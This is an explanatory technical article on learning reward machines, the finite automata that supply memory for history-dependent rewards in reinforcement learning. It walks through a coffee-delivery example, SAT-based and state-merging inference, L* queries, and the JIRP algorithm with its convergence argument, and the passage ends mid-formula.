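# Inferring the memory a task needs from demonstrations and reward traces

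## When does a reward depend on the past, and what is a reward machine?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, which describes its surroundings at that moment, and picks an action. The surroundings then move to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. An optimal policy earns the highest expected sum of rewards, usually discounted by a factor γ below 1 per step, so that a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts as γ¹⁰.

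The model assumes that the reward depends only on the present step, but many natural rewards are history-dependent, or non-Markovian. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, mention a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not had it yet, and a reward for serving food only if the server has washed their hands and has touched nothing dirty since. An agent that ignores this history learns a poor policy. Depending on how often people ask and what coffee costs to make, it may learn to make coffee always or never, regardless of requests.

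A reward machine is a small finite automaton that supplies the missing memory and outputs the rewards. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed it in 2018 for designers who could write the machine by hand. Often designers cannot do this. They may have records of rewards, or of somebody doing the task well, but not know which past events the reward depends on, in which case they must infer the machine from the records.

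### The coffee task

The running example is a variant of the office world that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) use to explain the idea in *Reward Machines*. A robot moves from cell to cell in a building. One cell has a coffee machine and another is the office. The robot's state is only the cell where it stands. It gets a reward of 1 on reaching the office if it has picked up coffee since its last rewarded delivery, and 0 at every other step.

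No reward function of only the present state and action can produce this reward. The robot, carrying coffee, must get 1 when it steps from the corridor into the office. If it then steps out and straight back in, it must get 0, even though the state, action and new state are the same as before.

The reward depends on the past because the state leaves out relevant information. If the state included the reading from a weight sensor on the robot's tray, the coffee task would be an ordinary Markov decision process. Gaon and Brafman observe that, except in pathological cases, some such addition to the state always exists. A designer who knows what matters can add it.

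The smallest possible office shows how much reward a robot loses when it can't remember whether it has coffee. The office has three cells in a row: the coffee machine on the left, a corridor in the middle and the office on the right. From either end the robot can only return to the middle, where it must choose left or right. A policy that sees only the current cell gets at most one reward ever if it always goes right, and none if it always goes left. Choosing at random does better. If the robot goes right with probability p, it needs on average 1/(1 − p) visits to the middle to fetch coffee and another 1/p to deliver it. The total is smallest at p = 1/2, where it is four visits of two steps each, or one reward every eight steps. A robot that remembers whether it has coffee gets one every four steps.

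### Labels, nodes and rewards

A reward machine does not work on states directly. A labelling function L first assigns to each state a label, the named event that holds there: c at the coffee machine, o in the office, n (for nothing) anywhere else. In the form that Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, use, the machine then consists of

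- a finite set of nodes, one of which is the initial node;
- a finite set of labels;
- a transition function δ, where δ(u, ℓ) is the node that follows when the machine is at node u and reads label ℓ;
- an output function r, where r(u, ℓ) is the reward paid on that transition.

Shehab and colleagues call the machine's states "nodes" to distinguish them from the environment's states. The reward machine for the coffee task needs two nodes, u₀ for when there is no coffee to deliver and u₁ for when there is.

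| Node | reads c | reads o | reads n |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (initial) | go to u₁, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |
| u₁ | stay, reward 0 | go to u₀, reward 1 | stay, reward 0 |

Here is its run on a sequence of eight labels:

| Label | o | c | n | c | o | o | c | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Node afterwards | u₀ | u₁ | u₁ | u₁ | u₀ | u₀ | u₁ | u₀ |

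The robot gets no reward on its first visit to the office because it has no coffee. Picking up a second cup makes no difference, since the machine is already at u₁. The label o appears four times, and the robot gets a reward two of those times.

Definitions of reward machines vary a little. Toro Icarte and colleagues let the machine read the whole set of events that hold at a step, attach labels to moves instead of states, and allow the output to be a reward function on states and actions. They call a machine that outputs plain numbers "simple"; in automata theory, this is a Mealy machine. They also allow terminal nodes, which end the task. Their coffee machine stops after one delivery, and it also stops, without reward, if the robot steps on one of the building's decorations, so a reward machine can encode a safety rule as well as a goal.

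*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that earns a reward of 1 at its destination only if it has obeyed the right-of-way rules for the whole journey. It must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection on an ordinary road and never stop at an intersection on a priority road. The reward machine for this task has one node for driving on a priority road, one for driving on an ordinary road, one for having stopped at an intersection on an ordinary road, and one for having broken a rule, which has no outgoing transitions.

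### The product process

Once the agent knows the node, the reward depends on the present again. The product process is the decision process whose states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a node. From (s, u), action a leads to (s′, u′) with probability

P′(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

and the step earns r(u, L(s′)). The environment moves by chance, exactly as it did before, while the node follows from the label with certainty. An agent that has the machine can therefore keep track of the node by itself, although no sensor shows it. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a policy earns the same expected discounted return in the product process as in the original task, so any standard learning algorithm will do. The price is a larger problem, with up to as many copies of each state as there are nodes.

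The three-cell office has six pairs of cell and machine state, but only four occur, because the reward machine is always in u₁ when the robot reaches the coffee machine and in u₀ when it reaches the office. In the middle cell, the best action depends on the machine state: left in u₀ and right in u₁. With γ = 0.9, the pair (middle, u₁) has value 1/(1 − 0.9⁴), about 2.91, because the robot gets a reward on its next step and every four steps after that. The pair (middle, u₀) is two steps further from its next reward, so its value is 0.81 times as large, about 2.36.

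### How many nodes a task needs

The coffee machine above has two nodes. We can use the Myhill–Nerode theorem from automata theory to check whether it could work with fewer or needs more. Two label histories are equivalent if every continuation earns the same rewards after one as after the other. Histories can share a node exactly when they are equivalent, so the smallest machine has one node for each class of equivalent histories.

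A machine's outputs depend only on its current node and the labels still to come, so if two histories lead to the same node, the machine gives the same rewards after both from then on. If some continuation earns different rewards after two histories, those histories must therefore lead to different nodes, so a machine needs at least as many nodes as there are classes. A machine with exactly one node per class can be built by letting the label ℓ lead from the class of a history h to the class of h followed by ℓ, with the reward for ℓ after h as the output. This is well defined because equivalent histories remain equivalent when the same label extends both. Every smallest machine is this one with its nodes renamed, and *Tree Automata* (2015) gives this uniqueness result for Mealy machines in general.

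In the coffee task, the continuation "o" earns 1 after the history "c" but 0 after "c, o", so one node is too few. The reward for an o depends only on whether a c has occurred since the last rewarded delivery. Histories that agree on this earn the same rewards under any continuation, so there are two classes of histories, and two nodes suffice.

Including the empty continuation can lead to a miscount of the classes. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (Frohme, 2019) carries the criterion over to Mealy machines by comparing the last output, and its definition admits the empty continuation. Under that definition, the coffee task would have three classes, because a history that has just ended in a reward would differ from one that has not. The coffee machine attaches its rewards to transitions, so only continuations of at least one label should count. A machine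 that attached its rewards to nodes would need the third node.

The criterion also shows what reward machines cannot express. Suppose the robot has a tray of unlimited size and earns a reward of 1 for every cup it brings, one cup per visit to the office. After five pick-ups the next five visits earn 1 each, and after six the next six do. No two numbers of cups are equivalent, so the machine would need infinitely many nodes. A tray that holds three cups needs only four. More generally, Toro Icarte and colleagues state that a machine can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe, which excludes unbounded counting. Ordinary reward machines also require that the same history always earns the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) covers noisy rewards, such as the price of ore of varying purity, with machines that output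 probability distributions.

In practice the criterion needs a qualification, because an environment may never produce certain label sequences. In the three-cell office an n always falls between c and o, so the reward a machine assigns to an o directly after a c doesn't affect the rewards the robot can receive. Xu and colleagues point out that several machines can therefore encode the same reward function.

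### Hidden facts and progress through the task

The coffee robot sees everything it needs to in its surroundings, so it only has to remember how far it has got with the task. An agent may also need memory because it can't see part of the environment, and the Myhill-Nerode count on rewards does not measure that need.

*Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, by Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, describes a task called the cookie domain, in which a reward machine can reproduce every reward and still be useless as memory. Three rooms open off a hallway. A button in the yellow room makes a cookie appear at random in either the red or the blue room. The agent sees only the room it is in and earns a reward of 1 for eating the cookie. "Ate a cookie" is one of the labels, and nothing else earns a reward, so a machine with a single node can reproduce every reward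 by giving 1 whenever that label occurs. With only one node, the machine cannot record whether the agent has pressed the button or which room it has found empty.

The same researchers give two better machines. The first has three nodes. The agent presses the button at the first node, tries the blue room at the second, and goes to the red room at the third if the blue one was empty. This is enough for an optimal policy. The second machine has four nodes, for no cookie, a cookie that could be in either room, a cookie in the red room, and a cookie in the blue room. They call it perfect, meaning that the current observation, node and action predict the next observation and reward as well as the entire history would. An optimal policy built on a perfect machine is also optimal for the original problem. The cookie domain therefore needs one node to account for the rewards, three to support an optimal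 policy, and four to predict what the agent will see.

In the coffee task, the rewards alone show that memory is needed, because the label o earns 1 on some visits and 0 on others. In the cookie domain, rewards never contradict the one-node machine, so the evidence for more nodes has to come from what the agent sees when it enters a room. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) makes a related distinction, based on whether the reward marks the steps at which the memory has to change. Even in the coffee task, the reward doesn't mark all of these steps. Picking up the cup changes the node but earns nothing, and it affects the reward only at the office door.

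### What a learner has to go on

The difficulty of the inference depends largely on the kind of data the learner has. Xu and colleagues use reward traces, which are sequences of labels with the reward received at each step. For the coffee robot, one such trace is n, c, n, o with rewards 0, 0, 0, 1. The learner is given the machine's inputs and outputs and has to infer only the nodes.

Shehab and colleagues give the learner the agent's full policy instead of rewards. The policy specifies the probability of each action for every state and every label history that can lead there. If a robot goes right from the middle cell after c, n but left after o, n, it must be at different nodes in the two cases, even though no rewards were observed. A demonstration is weaker evidence of the same kind, because it records only one run of the task. If the demonstrator always fetches coffee before going to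 the office, the recording never includes an office visit without coffee, so a learner cannot tell from it what such a visit would have earned.

Some learners can also ask questions. In Dana Angluin's classical L* algorithm, the learner either asks about a history it chooses, or proposes a complete automaton and receives a confirmation or a counterexample. Gaon and Brafman let the agent find the answers by trying the sequence itself. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) uses L* for an agent that knows how its environment behaves and needs to learn only the reward. Because a teacher may find it easier to compare sequences than to score them, *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) replaces the reward for a sequence with a judgement of which of two sequences is better.

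The designer has an environment, a list of labels that might matter, and data of one of these kinds. They want to find the number of nodes, the transition function and the output function of a machine that accounts for the data and would also account for new runs. Having the list of labels is a considerable assumption, and Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) do not make this assumption in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*.

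Even when the list of labels is given, there are many candidate machines. With two nodes and three labels, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to fill in the transition table. If the designer adds labels for mail and broken decorations, which might also matter, and allows four nodes, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, even before choosing the rewards. Requiring the machine to match the data doesn't narrow the choice enough. As long as no two reward traces conflict, one can build a machine with a separate node for every recorded history. This machine reproduces each trace exactly but doesn't help predict new ones, so most methods look for a machine with as few nodes as possible.

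## How is a machine found from traces that show the rewards?

The usual aim is a minimal machine, the one with the fewest nodes that reproduces every observed reward. Xu and colleagues call this an Occam's razor strategy. A firmer reason for it is that the learner then has to replace its machine only finitely many times, provided that candidate machines output only the finitely many rewards the task gives. The true machine reproduces every trace, so a minimal machine never has more nodes than the true one. Only finitely many machines are that small, and any that contradicts a new trace is ruled out permanently.

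### Sixteen machines for two traces

We return to the coffee task and drop the label n, which changes nothing. Suppose the learner has two traces. In the first, (o; 0), the robot goes straight to the office and gets 0. In the second, (c, o; 0, 1), it fetches coffee and gets 0, then goes to the office and gets 1.

A machine with one node reads every o at that node, so it would have to pay both 0 and 1 for it. Two nodes are the least that can work. A two-node machine has four transitions and four rewards to fill in, each with two options, which makes 2⁸ = 256 machines. The traces settle four of the eight entries. At u₀, both o and c pay 0. The label c must lead from u₀ to u₁, because the o that follows pays 1 and an o at u₀ pays 0. At u₁, then, o pays 1. The other four entries are free:

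| Node | reads c | reads o |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ (initial) | go to u₁, reward 0 | go to ?, reward 0 |
| u₁ | go to ?, reward ? | go to ?, reward 1 |

This leaves 2⁴ = 16 machines, and no two give the same rewards on every label sequence. One is the coffee machine. Another rewards every office visit after the robot has fetched its first coffee. In a third, a second cup cancels the first, and a fourth rewards the second cup.

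Three further traces from the coffee task cut the sixteen down to one:

| Further trace | What follows from it | Machines left |
|---|---|---|
| (c, c, o; 0, 0, 1) | at u₁, c pays 0 and stays | 4 |
| (o, o; 0, 0) | at u₀, o stays | 2 |
| (c, o, o; 0, 1, 0) | at u₁, o leads back to u₀ | 1 |

The single trace o, o, c, c, o, o with rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 would give the same result on its own. But if the robot only alternates between coffee and office, ten of the sixteen machines remain, however many deliveries it makes.

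### The search as a satisfiability problem

Nobody wants to go through the machines one by one, since their number explodes with the number of nodes. Xu and colleagues instead translate the question "is there a machine with n nodes that fits these traces?" into a Boolean satisfiability problem. Such a problem consists of a formula over true-or-false variables, and a solver looks for values that make the formula true. Three kinds of variable are enough:

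- d(p, ℓ, q): label ℓ takes the machine from node p to node q;
- w(p, ℓ, r): the machine pays r when it reads ℓ at node p;
- x(h, p): the machine is at node p after the history h, where h is a recorded trace or the beginning of one.

The formula requires four things of them:

1. For each node p and label ℓ, exactly one of the d(p, ℓ, q) is true and exactly one of the w(p, ℓ, r). This makes the machine deterministic and complete.
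2. For the empty history, x is true at the initial node and false at all others.
3. If x(h, p) and d(p, ℓ, q) are true, so is x(hℓ, q), for every recorded history hℓ.
4. If x(h, p) is true, so is w(p, ℓ, r), where r is the reward on record for ℓ after h.

For the two coffee traces and n = 1, the machine is at u₀ both before the o with reward 0 and before the o with reward 1. Rule 4 therefore requires w(u₀, o, 0) and w(u₀, o, 1) to both be true, which rule 1 forbids. For n = 2, the formula has 24 variables and 36 clauses, and each solution describes one of the sixteen machines. The solver returns the first solution it finds.

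The supplementary proof in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows why an encoding of this kind is correct. By induction along each trace, the x variable of the node that the machine actually reaches is true, so rule 4 forces the recorded reward. Conversely, the runs of any machine that fits the traces give the values of all the variables. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) proves both directions for machines whose transitions carry formulas instead of labels. For these machines, determinism means that no two formulas on the transitions out of a node can hold at once.

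The learner starts with n = 1 and adds a node whenever the solver reports that no solution exists. The first n that works gives a minimal machine. Every larger n works too, because an extra node does no harm, so Xu and colleagues note that a binary search would also work. The search ends at the latest when every recorded history has its own node, unless two traces have the same labels but different rewards. In that case it never ends, because no machine can produce both. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) encounters this problem with an agent that may be mistaken about which labels hold where, and notes that the search needs an upper bound on the number of nodes. Noise in the recorded rewards or labels can cause the same problem.

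Other solvers can replace the satisfiability solver. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming, and encodes the conditions under which a transition does not fire to shrink the search space. In *Learning Reward Machines* (2021), Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues tried integer programming, constraint programming and local search, and local search worked best. They look for the machine that best predicts the next observation rather than the smallest one that reproduces the rewards, because in the cookie domain the smallest one is useless as memory.

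### Gold's result and state merging

The formula stays manageable because each recorded step adds n² clauses under rule 3 and n under rule 4, but solving it is hard. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that it is NP-complete to decide whether an automaton with at most k nodes fits a given set of examples, and Xu and colleagues point out that the same holds for reward machines. Checking a proposed machine against the traces is quick, but a method that always finds one in time polynomial in the size of the data would exist only if P = NP, which few people believe. Gaon and Brafman also cite a 1989 result by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn automata from random examples even approximately.

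Xu and colleagues report that the satisfiability search does not scale to large problems. Their alternative, state merging, needs less computation and works by merging the machine's nodes, or states. They adapt RPNI, a 1992 algorithm by José Oncina and Pedro García. It starts from the tree-shaped machine with one node per recorded history and tries to merge its nodes in pairs. If a merged node has two successors for the same label, the algorithm merges those too. If a merged node would give two different rewards for the same label, the algorithm undoes the merge. Otherwise it keeps the merge and never reconsiders it. The running time is polynomial in the total length of the traces.

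The tree for the three traces in the table of further traces above has eight nodes. Suppose the algorithm takes histories in order of length, with c before o, and compares each with the nodes it has already kept.

- The node for c cannot merge with the start, because o pays 1 at one and 0 at the other.
- The node for o can merge with the start, and takes the node for o, o with it.
- The node for c, c cannot merge with the start, but it can merge with the node for c.
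- The node for c, o merges with the start, and takes the node for c, o, o with it.

Two nodes are left, and they form the coffee machine.

These three traces are what automata theory calls a characteristic sample. A set of a machine's traces is characteristic for a learning algorithm if the algorithm returns that machine from any set of the machine's traces that includes it. For a machine with n nodes and m labels, roughly mn² traces of fewer than 2n labels each are enough for state merging. One takes a shortest history to each node, extends it by each label, and follows each result with continuations that separate it from the other nodes. Gold's result therefore concerns data that may lack such traces, and learning takes little computation when the data include them. However, a learner that doesn't know the machine cannot tell whether its data include them.

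State merging can go wrong when the traces do not include every transition. From the original two traces, it finds two nodes but has no record of reading c at u₁. Xu and colleagues send every such missing transition to an extra sink node with an arbitrary fixed reward. Under this machine, a robot that picked up a second cup would get the same reward at every step from then on.

An early wrong merge can also do damage that later steps can't repair. Suppose that the office pays on even-numbered steps only, whatever the robot has done before. Two nodes suffice, one for odd steps and one for even. Let the traces be

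The traces are (o; 0), (c, o; 0, 1), (o, c, c, o; 0, 0, 0, 1) and (c, c, c, c, o; 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

In the same order as before, the algorithm merges the node for o with the start, because nothing yet rules this out. But the two nodes differ, because one step has passed at the node for o and none at the start. After that, neither the node for c, c nor the node for c, c, c can merge with any node the algorithm has kept, and it ends with four nodes and a sink. The satisfiability search would find two nodes for the same traces.

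Gaon and Brafman use a variant called evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), which first tries the merges supported by the most data. Even so, they had to restrict the data to keep the automata small. They shortened the traces and kept at most 1,000 unrewarded ones. If the resulting automaton had more than 20 nodes, they halved the maximum length of the unrewarded traces and tried again. *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (2023), which builds on their work, criticises the learners they used as sensitive to noise and prone to producing large automata even when the reward has a simple structure.

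### Asking for the traces that are missing

An agent that can act in the environment can collect informative traces instead of waiting for them. Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, determines which traces are missing. It keeps an observation table with a row for each history it is considering and a column for each continuation. Each cell holds the reward that the last label of the continuation earns when the continuation follows the history. Filling in a cell takes a membership question, which asks what reward that label sequence earns.

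For the coffee task, the learner begins with the empty history as its only node and compares it with the histories c and o. The row for o is the same as the row for the empty history. The row for c is different, so c becomes a node of its own, and the learner adds its extensions c, c and c, o:

| Row | History | then c | then o |
|---|---|---|---|
| node u₀ | (empty) | 0 | 0 |
| node u₁ | c | 0 | 1 |
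| extension | o | 0 | 0 |
| extension | c, c | 0 | 1 |
| extension | c, o | 0 | 0 |

Every extension now has the same row as some node, so the table is "closed" and the learner can build a machine from it. After c, c the machine is at u₁, because the row for c, c matches the row for u₁, and after c, o it is back at u₀. Filling the ten cells takes only six runs of the robot, because a run of c, c, o also gives the rewards for c and for c, c. The table must also be "consistent", meaning that if two histories listed as nodes have equal rows, their extensions by the same label must have equal rows too. Otherwise the learner adds a continuation that separates the two histories.

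The learner then asks an equivalence question: whether its machine is right. If it isn't, the learner receives a counterexample, a sequence on which the machine predicts the wrong rewards, and uses it to extend the table. Each counterexample yields at least one new node, so learning a machine with n nodes takes at most n − 1 counterexamples. The number of membership questions is also polynomial in n. This does not contradict Gold's theorem, because the learner chooses its own data and gets answers to its questions.

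### The environment as teacher

Reinforcement learning has no teacher who knows the machine, so the agent must get the answers from the environment. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards, and that it can reset the environment at any time. To answer a membership question, the agent has to make a given label sequence happen in an environment that moves partly by chance. The paper treats this as a planning problem whose states are pairs (s, i), where s is the environment state and i is the number of labels in the sequence that have occurred so far. A wrong label sends the agent back to the start. A model checker, a program that computes probabilities in such processes, finds either the policy most likely to produce the sequence or the one that needs the fewest steps on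 average, including resets. If the best policy succeeds one time in ten, the agent has a 90% chance of getting an answer within 22 attempts.

Equivalence questions are harder, since no finite number of runs proves a machine right without a bound on its size. With such a bound, a finite set of test sequences is enough, and an earlier paper by Rens and Raskin combined L* with tests of that kind. The later paper instead has the agent act optimally according to its current machine until a reward contradicts it. If the machine wrongly predicts low rewards everywhere, the agent may never go where it would discover the error, so a human expert supplies a value that a good policy should be able to reach. If the optimal value under the current machine is lower, the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample.

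Rens and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agent will eventually earn at least the expert's value if that value is achievable. If it isn't, the agent keeps looking for counterexamples forever. Even when the guarantee holds, the learned machine may be wrong. For example, a coffee robot whose machine has the wrong transition for a second cup would never discover the error, because its optimal policy never picks one up.

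The researchers tested the method on three small grid tasks, in which the agent fails to move 5% of the time. The learner needed on average 835 membership questions for a treasure hunt, 850 for a small abstract task and 6,060 for an office robot that delivers mail or doughnuts on request. In the office task it returned a smaller machine than the one the researchers had written, because theirs contained two pairs of equivalent nodes. The reported counterexample counts, 509 for the treasure hunt and 152 for the office, are puzzling because L* should need at most one per node and the machines are small. The method earned more reward than a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. But that network was given only counts of past observations, not their order, and the researchers say they did not try to build an excellent competitor.

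*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that the agent knows its environment. For each membership question, the method builds a temporary reward machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the next label in the requested sequence occurs, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect those rewards. It learns the real task with a separate set of action values. In five tasks set in an office grid and a Minecraft-like grid, with ten runs each, the method reached an optimal policy every time. A learner that used the satisfiability search on passively collected traces did so in only one of the five tasks within the allotted steps. On that task, the active learner needed about 4.0 million steps and the passive one about 4.5 million. The paper's introduction claims that the method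 converges at least "88.8% faster", but this figure seems to come from the ratio of those two numbers, which means about 11% fewer steps.

### Sequences that never happen

Gaon and Brafman compare L* with the state-merging method EDSM, and the outcome depends on how easily the agent can produce the sequences L* requests. In one task, the agent repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms and earns a reward for a certain order of picks. It can play any sequence at will, and L* did much better than EDSM. In the other task, a robot on a grid cleans stains and collects fruit. L* requests sequences of exact states and actions instead of a few named events, but moves go in the intended direction only 60% of the time, so a sequence of ten moves comes out as planned in about 0.6% of attempts. When the reward was for picking fruit after cleaning both stains, L* made no significant progress, while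 EDSM combined with the learning algorithm R-max came close to the optimum after about 8 million steps. When the reward was for picking fruit directly after two moves to the right, which is a short pattern, L* reached the optimal policy and EDSM got stuck.

Their convergence proof assumes that every step of a requested sequence has some positive probability. In practice, the agent gives up after a fixed number of attempts and records the sequence as unrewarded. Xu, Wu and colleagues do something similar after 500 episodes, which at 800 steps each can take 400,000 steps for one sequence. They keep a list of these provisional answers and correct the table if a listed sequence turns up later. This corrects the answers for rare sequences, but an impossible sequence never turns up, so its answer stays in the table.

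The answer recorded for an impossible sequence cannot affect any reward the agent will receive, but it can affect the size of the machine. In the three-cell office with the label n restored, an o never comes directly after a c. If the learner records a reward of 0 for every impossible sequence, an o gets 0 right after c but 1 after c, n, so the histories c and c, n need different nodes. The machine must then track whether the robot is in the middle or at an end as well as whether it has coffee, which takes four nodes. It needs a fifth for histories that cannot occur, after which every reward is 0. L* would return all five nodes, although a two-node machine reproduces every reward that the robot can get. Gaon and Brafman saw the same effect on a larger scale in the fruit task, where L* slowly learned a big automaton that fitted only the particular map.

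The satisfiability search avoids this problem because it imposes no condition on unrecorded sequences. The solver can assign an impossible sequence whatever rewards minimize the number of nodes, which is two for the three-cell office.

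## How can an agent learn the machine and its policy at the same time?

An agent that meets a new task has to produce its own traces, which makes the problem circular. It needs the machine in order to act well. In the three-cell office, the two-node machine doubles the reward the robot can earn. But finding the machine requires traces that distinguish the candidates, and the agent's policy determines which traces it gets. A robot that always fetches coffee first never learns that visiting the office without coffee earns nothing.

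The usual approach is to start with a machine that is probably wrong, act on it, and replace it when experience contradicts it. Xu and colleagues and Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed such algorithms at about the same time. The first replaces the machine when the agent receives a reward that the machine did not predict, and the second does so when the agent observes an event that the machine had ruled out.

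### Acting on a guessed machine

The algorithm of Xu and colleagues, called JIRP (joint inference of reward machines and policies), builds on Q-learning. Q-learning keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the discounted reward that the agent can expect after action a in state s, and corrects the estimate after every step. With a machine, the agent keeps one such table per node. When action a takes it from state s to s′ with reward r, and the node changes from u to u′, it makes the update

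q_u(s, a) ← q_u(s, a) + α [r + γ max q_u′(s′, a′) − q_u(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the next actions a′ and the learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. This is ordinary Q-learning on the product process. The machine also gives the reward and next node for every other node, so a single step can update all the tables. When the robot enters the office without coffee and earns nothing, it can also update the table for u₁, where the same step would have earned 1.

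JIRP then repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs an episode. It usually takes the action with the highest value at its current state and node, and with a small probability ε it takes a random one.
2. It updates the tables, using the reward it actually received for the current node and the machine's rewards for the other nodes.
3. At the end of the episode, it compares the rewards it received with those the machine predicts for the same labels.
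4. If they differ, it adds the trace to its collection, infers a new minimal machine from the whole collection with the satisfiability search, and starts the tables afresh.

The table shows one possible run in the three-cell office, with episodes of five steps that start in the middle.

| Current machine | Contradicting episode | Predicted | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| one node, never pays | c, n, o, n, c | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
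| one node, pays for every o | o, n, o, n, o | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| two nodes, pays for every o after the first c | c, n, o, n, o | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| two nodes, a second cup cancels the first | c, n, c, n, o | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The coffee machine fits all four traces, and if the solver returns it, no later episode can contradict it. The last contradiction is the hardest to find because the best policy for the fourth machine is already the best policy for the real task, and an agent following it never fetches a second cup. The agent can discover the mistake only by taking a random action in the middle cell.

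Starting afresh with every new machine wastes experience, so Xu and colleagues carry over some of the tables. They call nodes of two machines equivalent if every label sequence produces the same rewards from either node. They prove that equivalent nodes have the same optimal values when both machines encode the task's rewards. In the run above, the only node of the second machine is equivalent to u₁ of the third, since both reward every o from then on, so its table can be reused there. No other change of machine in the run leaves equivalent nodes. The agent can also save computation by collecting contradicting traces over a batch of episodes before it infers a new machine.

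### Why the loop converges

Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 as the number of episodes grows without limit. The theorem mainly requires that the learner always infers a minimal machine, that it never stops taking random actions, and that each episode lasts at least 2^(|S|+1) · (k + 1) − 1 steps, where |S| is the number of states and k is the number of nodes in the true machine. For the three-cell office, the minimum is 47 steps.

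The proof starts from exploration, which gives each available action a probability of at least ε divided by the number of actions at every step. Every run that the environment allows and that fits into an episode therefore has at least some fixed positive probability in each episode, whatever the current machine is. The probability that a given run never happens in n episodes shrinks to zero as n grows.

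The agent changes its machine only finitely often, because minimal machines never have more nodes than the true one and the agent never returns to a contradicted machine. Suppose episodes are long enough that any machine that predicts a wrong reward on a possible label sequence also does so on one that fits in a single episode. Exploration would eventually produce such a sequence, and the agent would replace the machine. The last machine must therefore agree with the true one on every possible label sequence. From then on, the agent is doing Q-learning on a fixed product process, which is known to converge.

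Episodes are long enough to contain a sequence that distinguishes two automata if they differ. Xu and colleagues use the standard fact that if two automata with a and b nodes differ, they differ on some sequence of at most a + b − 1 symbols. They apply it to automata that combine a machine with the environment. Because several states can share a label, such an automaton has to track the set of states where the agent could be. There are up to 2^|S| such sets, which makes the bound on sequence length exponential in |S|.

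A more direct argument gives a much smaller bound. In an episode where the two machines end up predicting different rewards, each step has a state, a node of the true machine and a node of the learned machine. If the same triple appears twice, cutting out the steps in between leaves the disagreement at the end intact. The shortest such episode therefore has at most |S| · k² steps, which is 12 in the three-cell office. For an office of 108 cells and a three-node machine, this bound is 972 steps, while the exponential bound exceeds 10³⁰.

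The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and convergence can be slow. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes each action that its current policy does not favour with probability 2.5%, so it takes a particular sequence of three such actions about once in 64,000 attempts.

### The tests of JIRP

Xu and colleagues tested JIRP on the right-of-way task for cars, on four tasks in an office grid of 9 by 12 cells, and on four tasks in a Minecraft-like grid of 21 by 21 cells. One of the Minecraft-like tasks is to make a bow by going to the workbench, getting wood, returning to the workbench and then using the factory. In both grids, the agent has a 5% chance of slipping into the cell on each side. The results are averages over ten runs.

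| Setting | Episode length | JIRP reaches an optimal policy | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 100 | within 100,000 steps | near zero after 2 million steps |
| Office | 1,000 | within 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimum within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft-like | 400 | within 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimum within 600,000 steps |

In these tests, the agent used state merging instead of the satisfiability search. State merging may not return a minimal machine, so the theorem does not cover this version, but the agent still reached optimal policies.

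The baselines were weak. One was Q-learning with an added list of the labels seen so far, and the other was a hierarchical learner that chose which label to aim for next. The list doesn't record order or repetition. Once the car has been on a priority road and has stopped at one intersection, the list stays the same until the car reaches the destination, so the learner cannot tell from it whether the car is on a priority road now or has broken a rule. The comparison shows that the right memory helps, but not how JIRP compares with learners that have a more capable memory. The researchers also didn't include an agent that had the true machine from the start, which would have shown how much worse JIRP does because it has to infer the machine.

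### Choosing the machine that predicts best

JIRP would fail in the cookie domain, where the agent has to remember whether it has pressed the button and which room it has found empty. A one-node machine reproduces every reward there, so JIRP would never replace it.

Toro Icarte and colleagues considered looking for the machine whose optimal policy earns the most, but this requires solving the task for every candidate. They chose to measure how narrowly a machine predicts the next observation. Even that is expensive when observations are images, so they only ask which labels can come next. For each node u and label ℓ, the prediction set N(u, ℓ) contains every label that followed ℓ at node u somewhere in the data. (Here a label is the whole set of events that hold at a step, such as "in the blue room, cookie visible".) The learner then looks for a machine with at most a given number of nodes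 that minimises

Σ log |N(u_t, ℓ_t)|,

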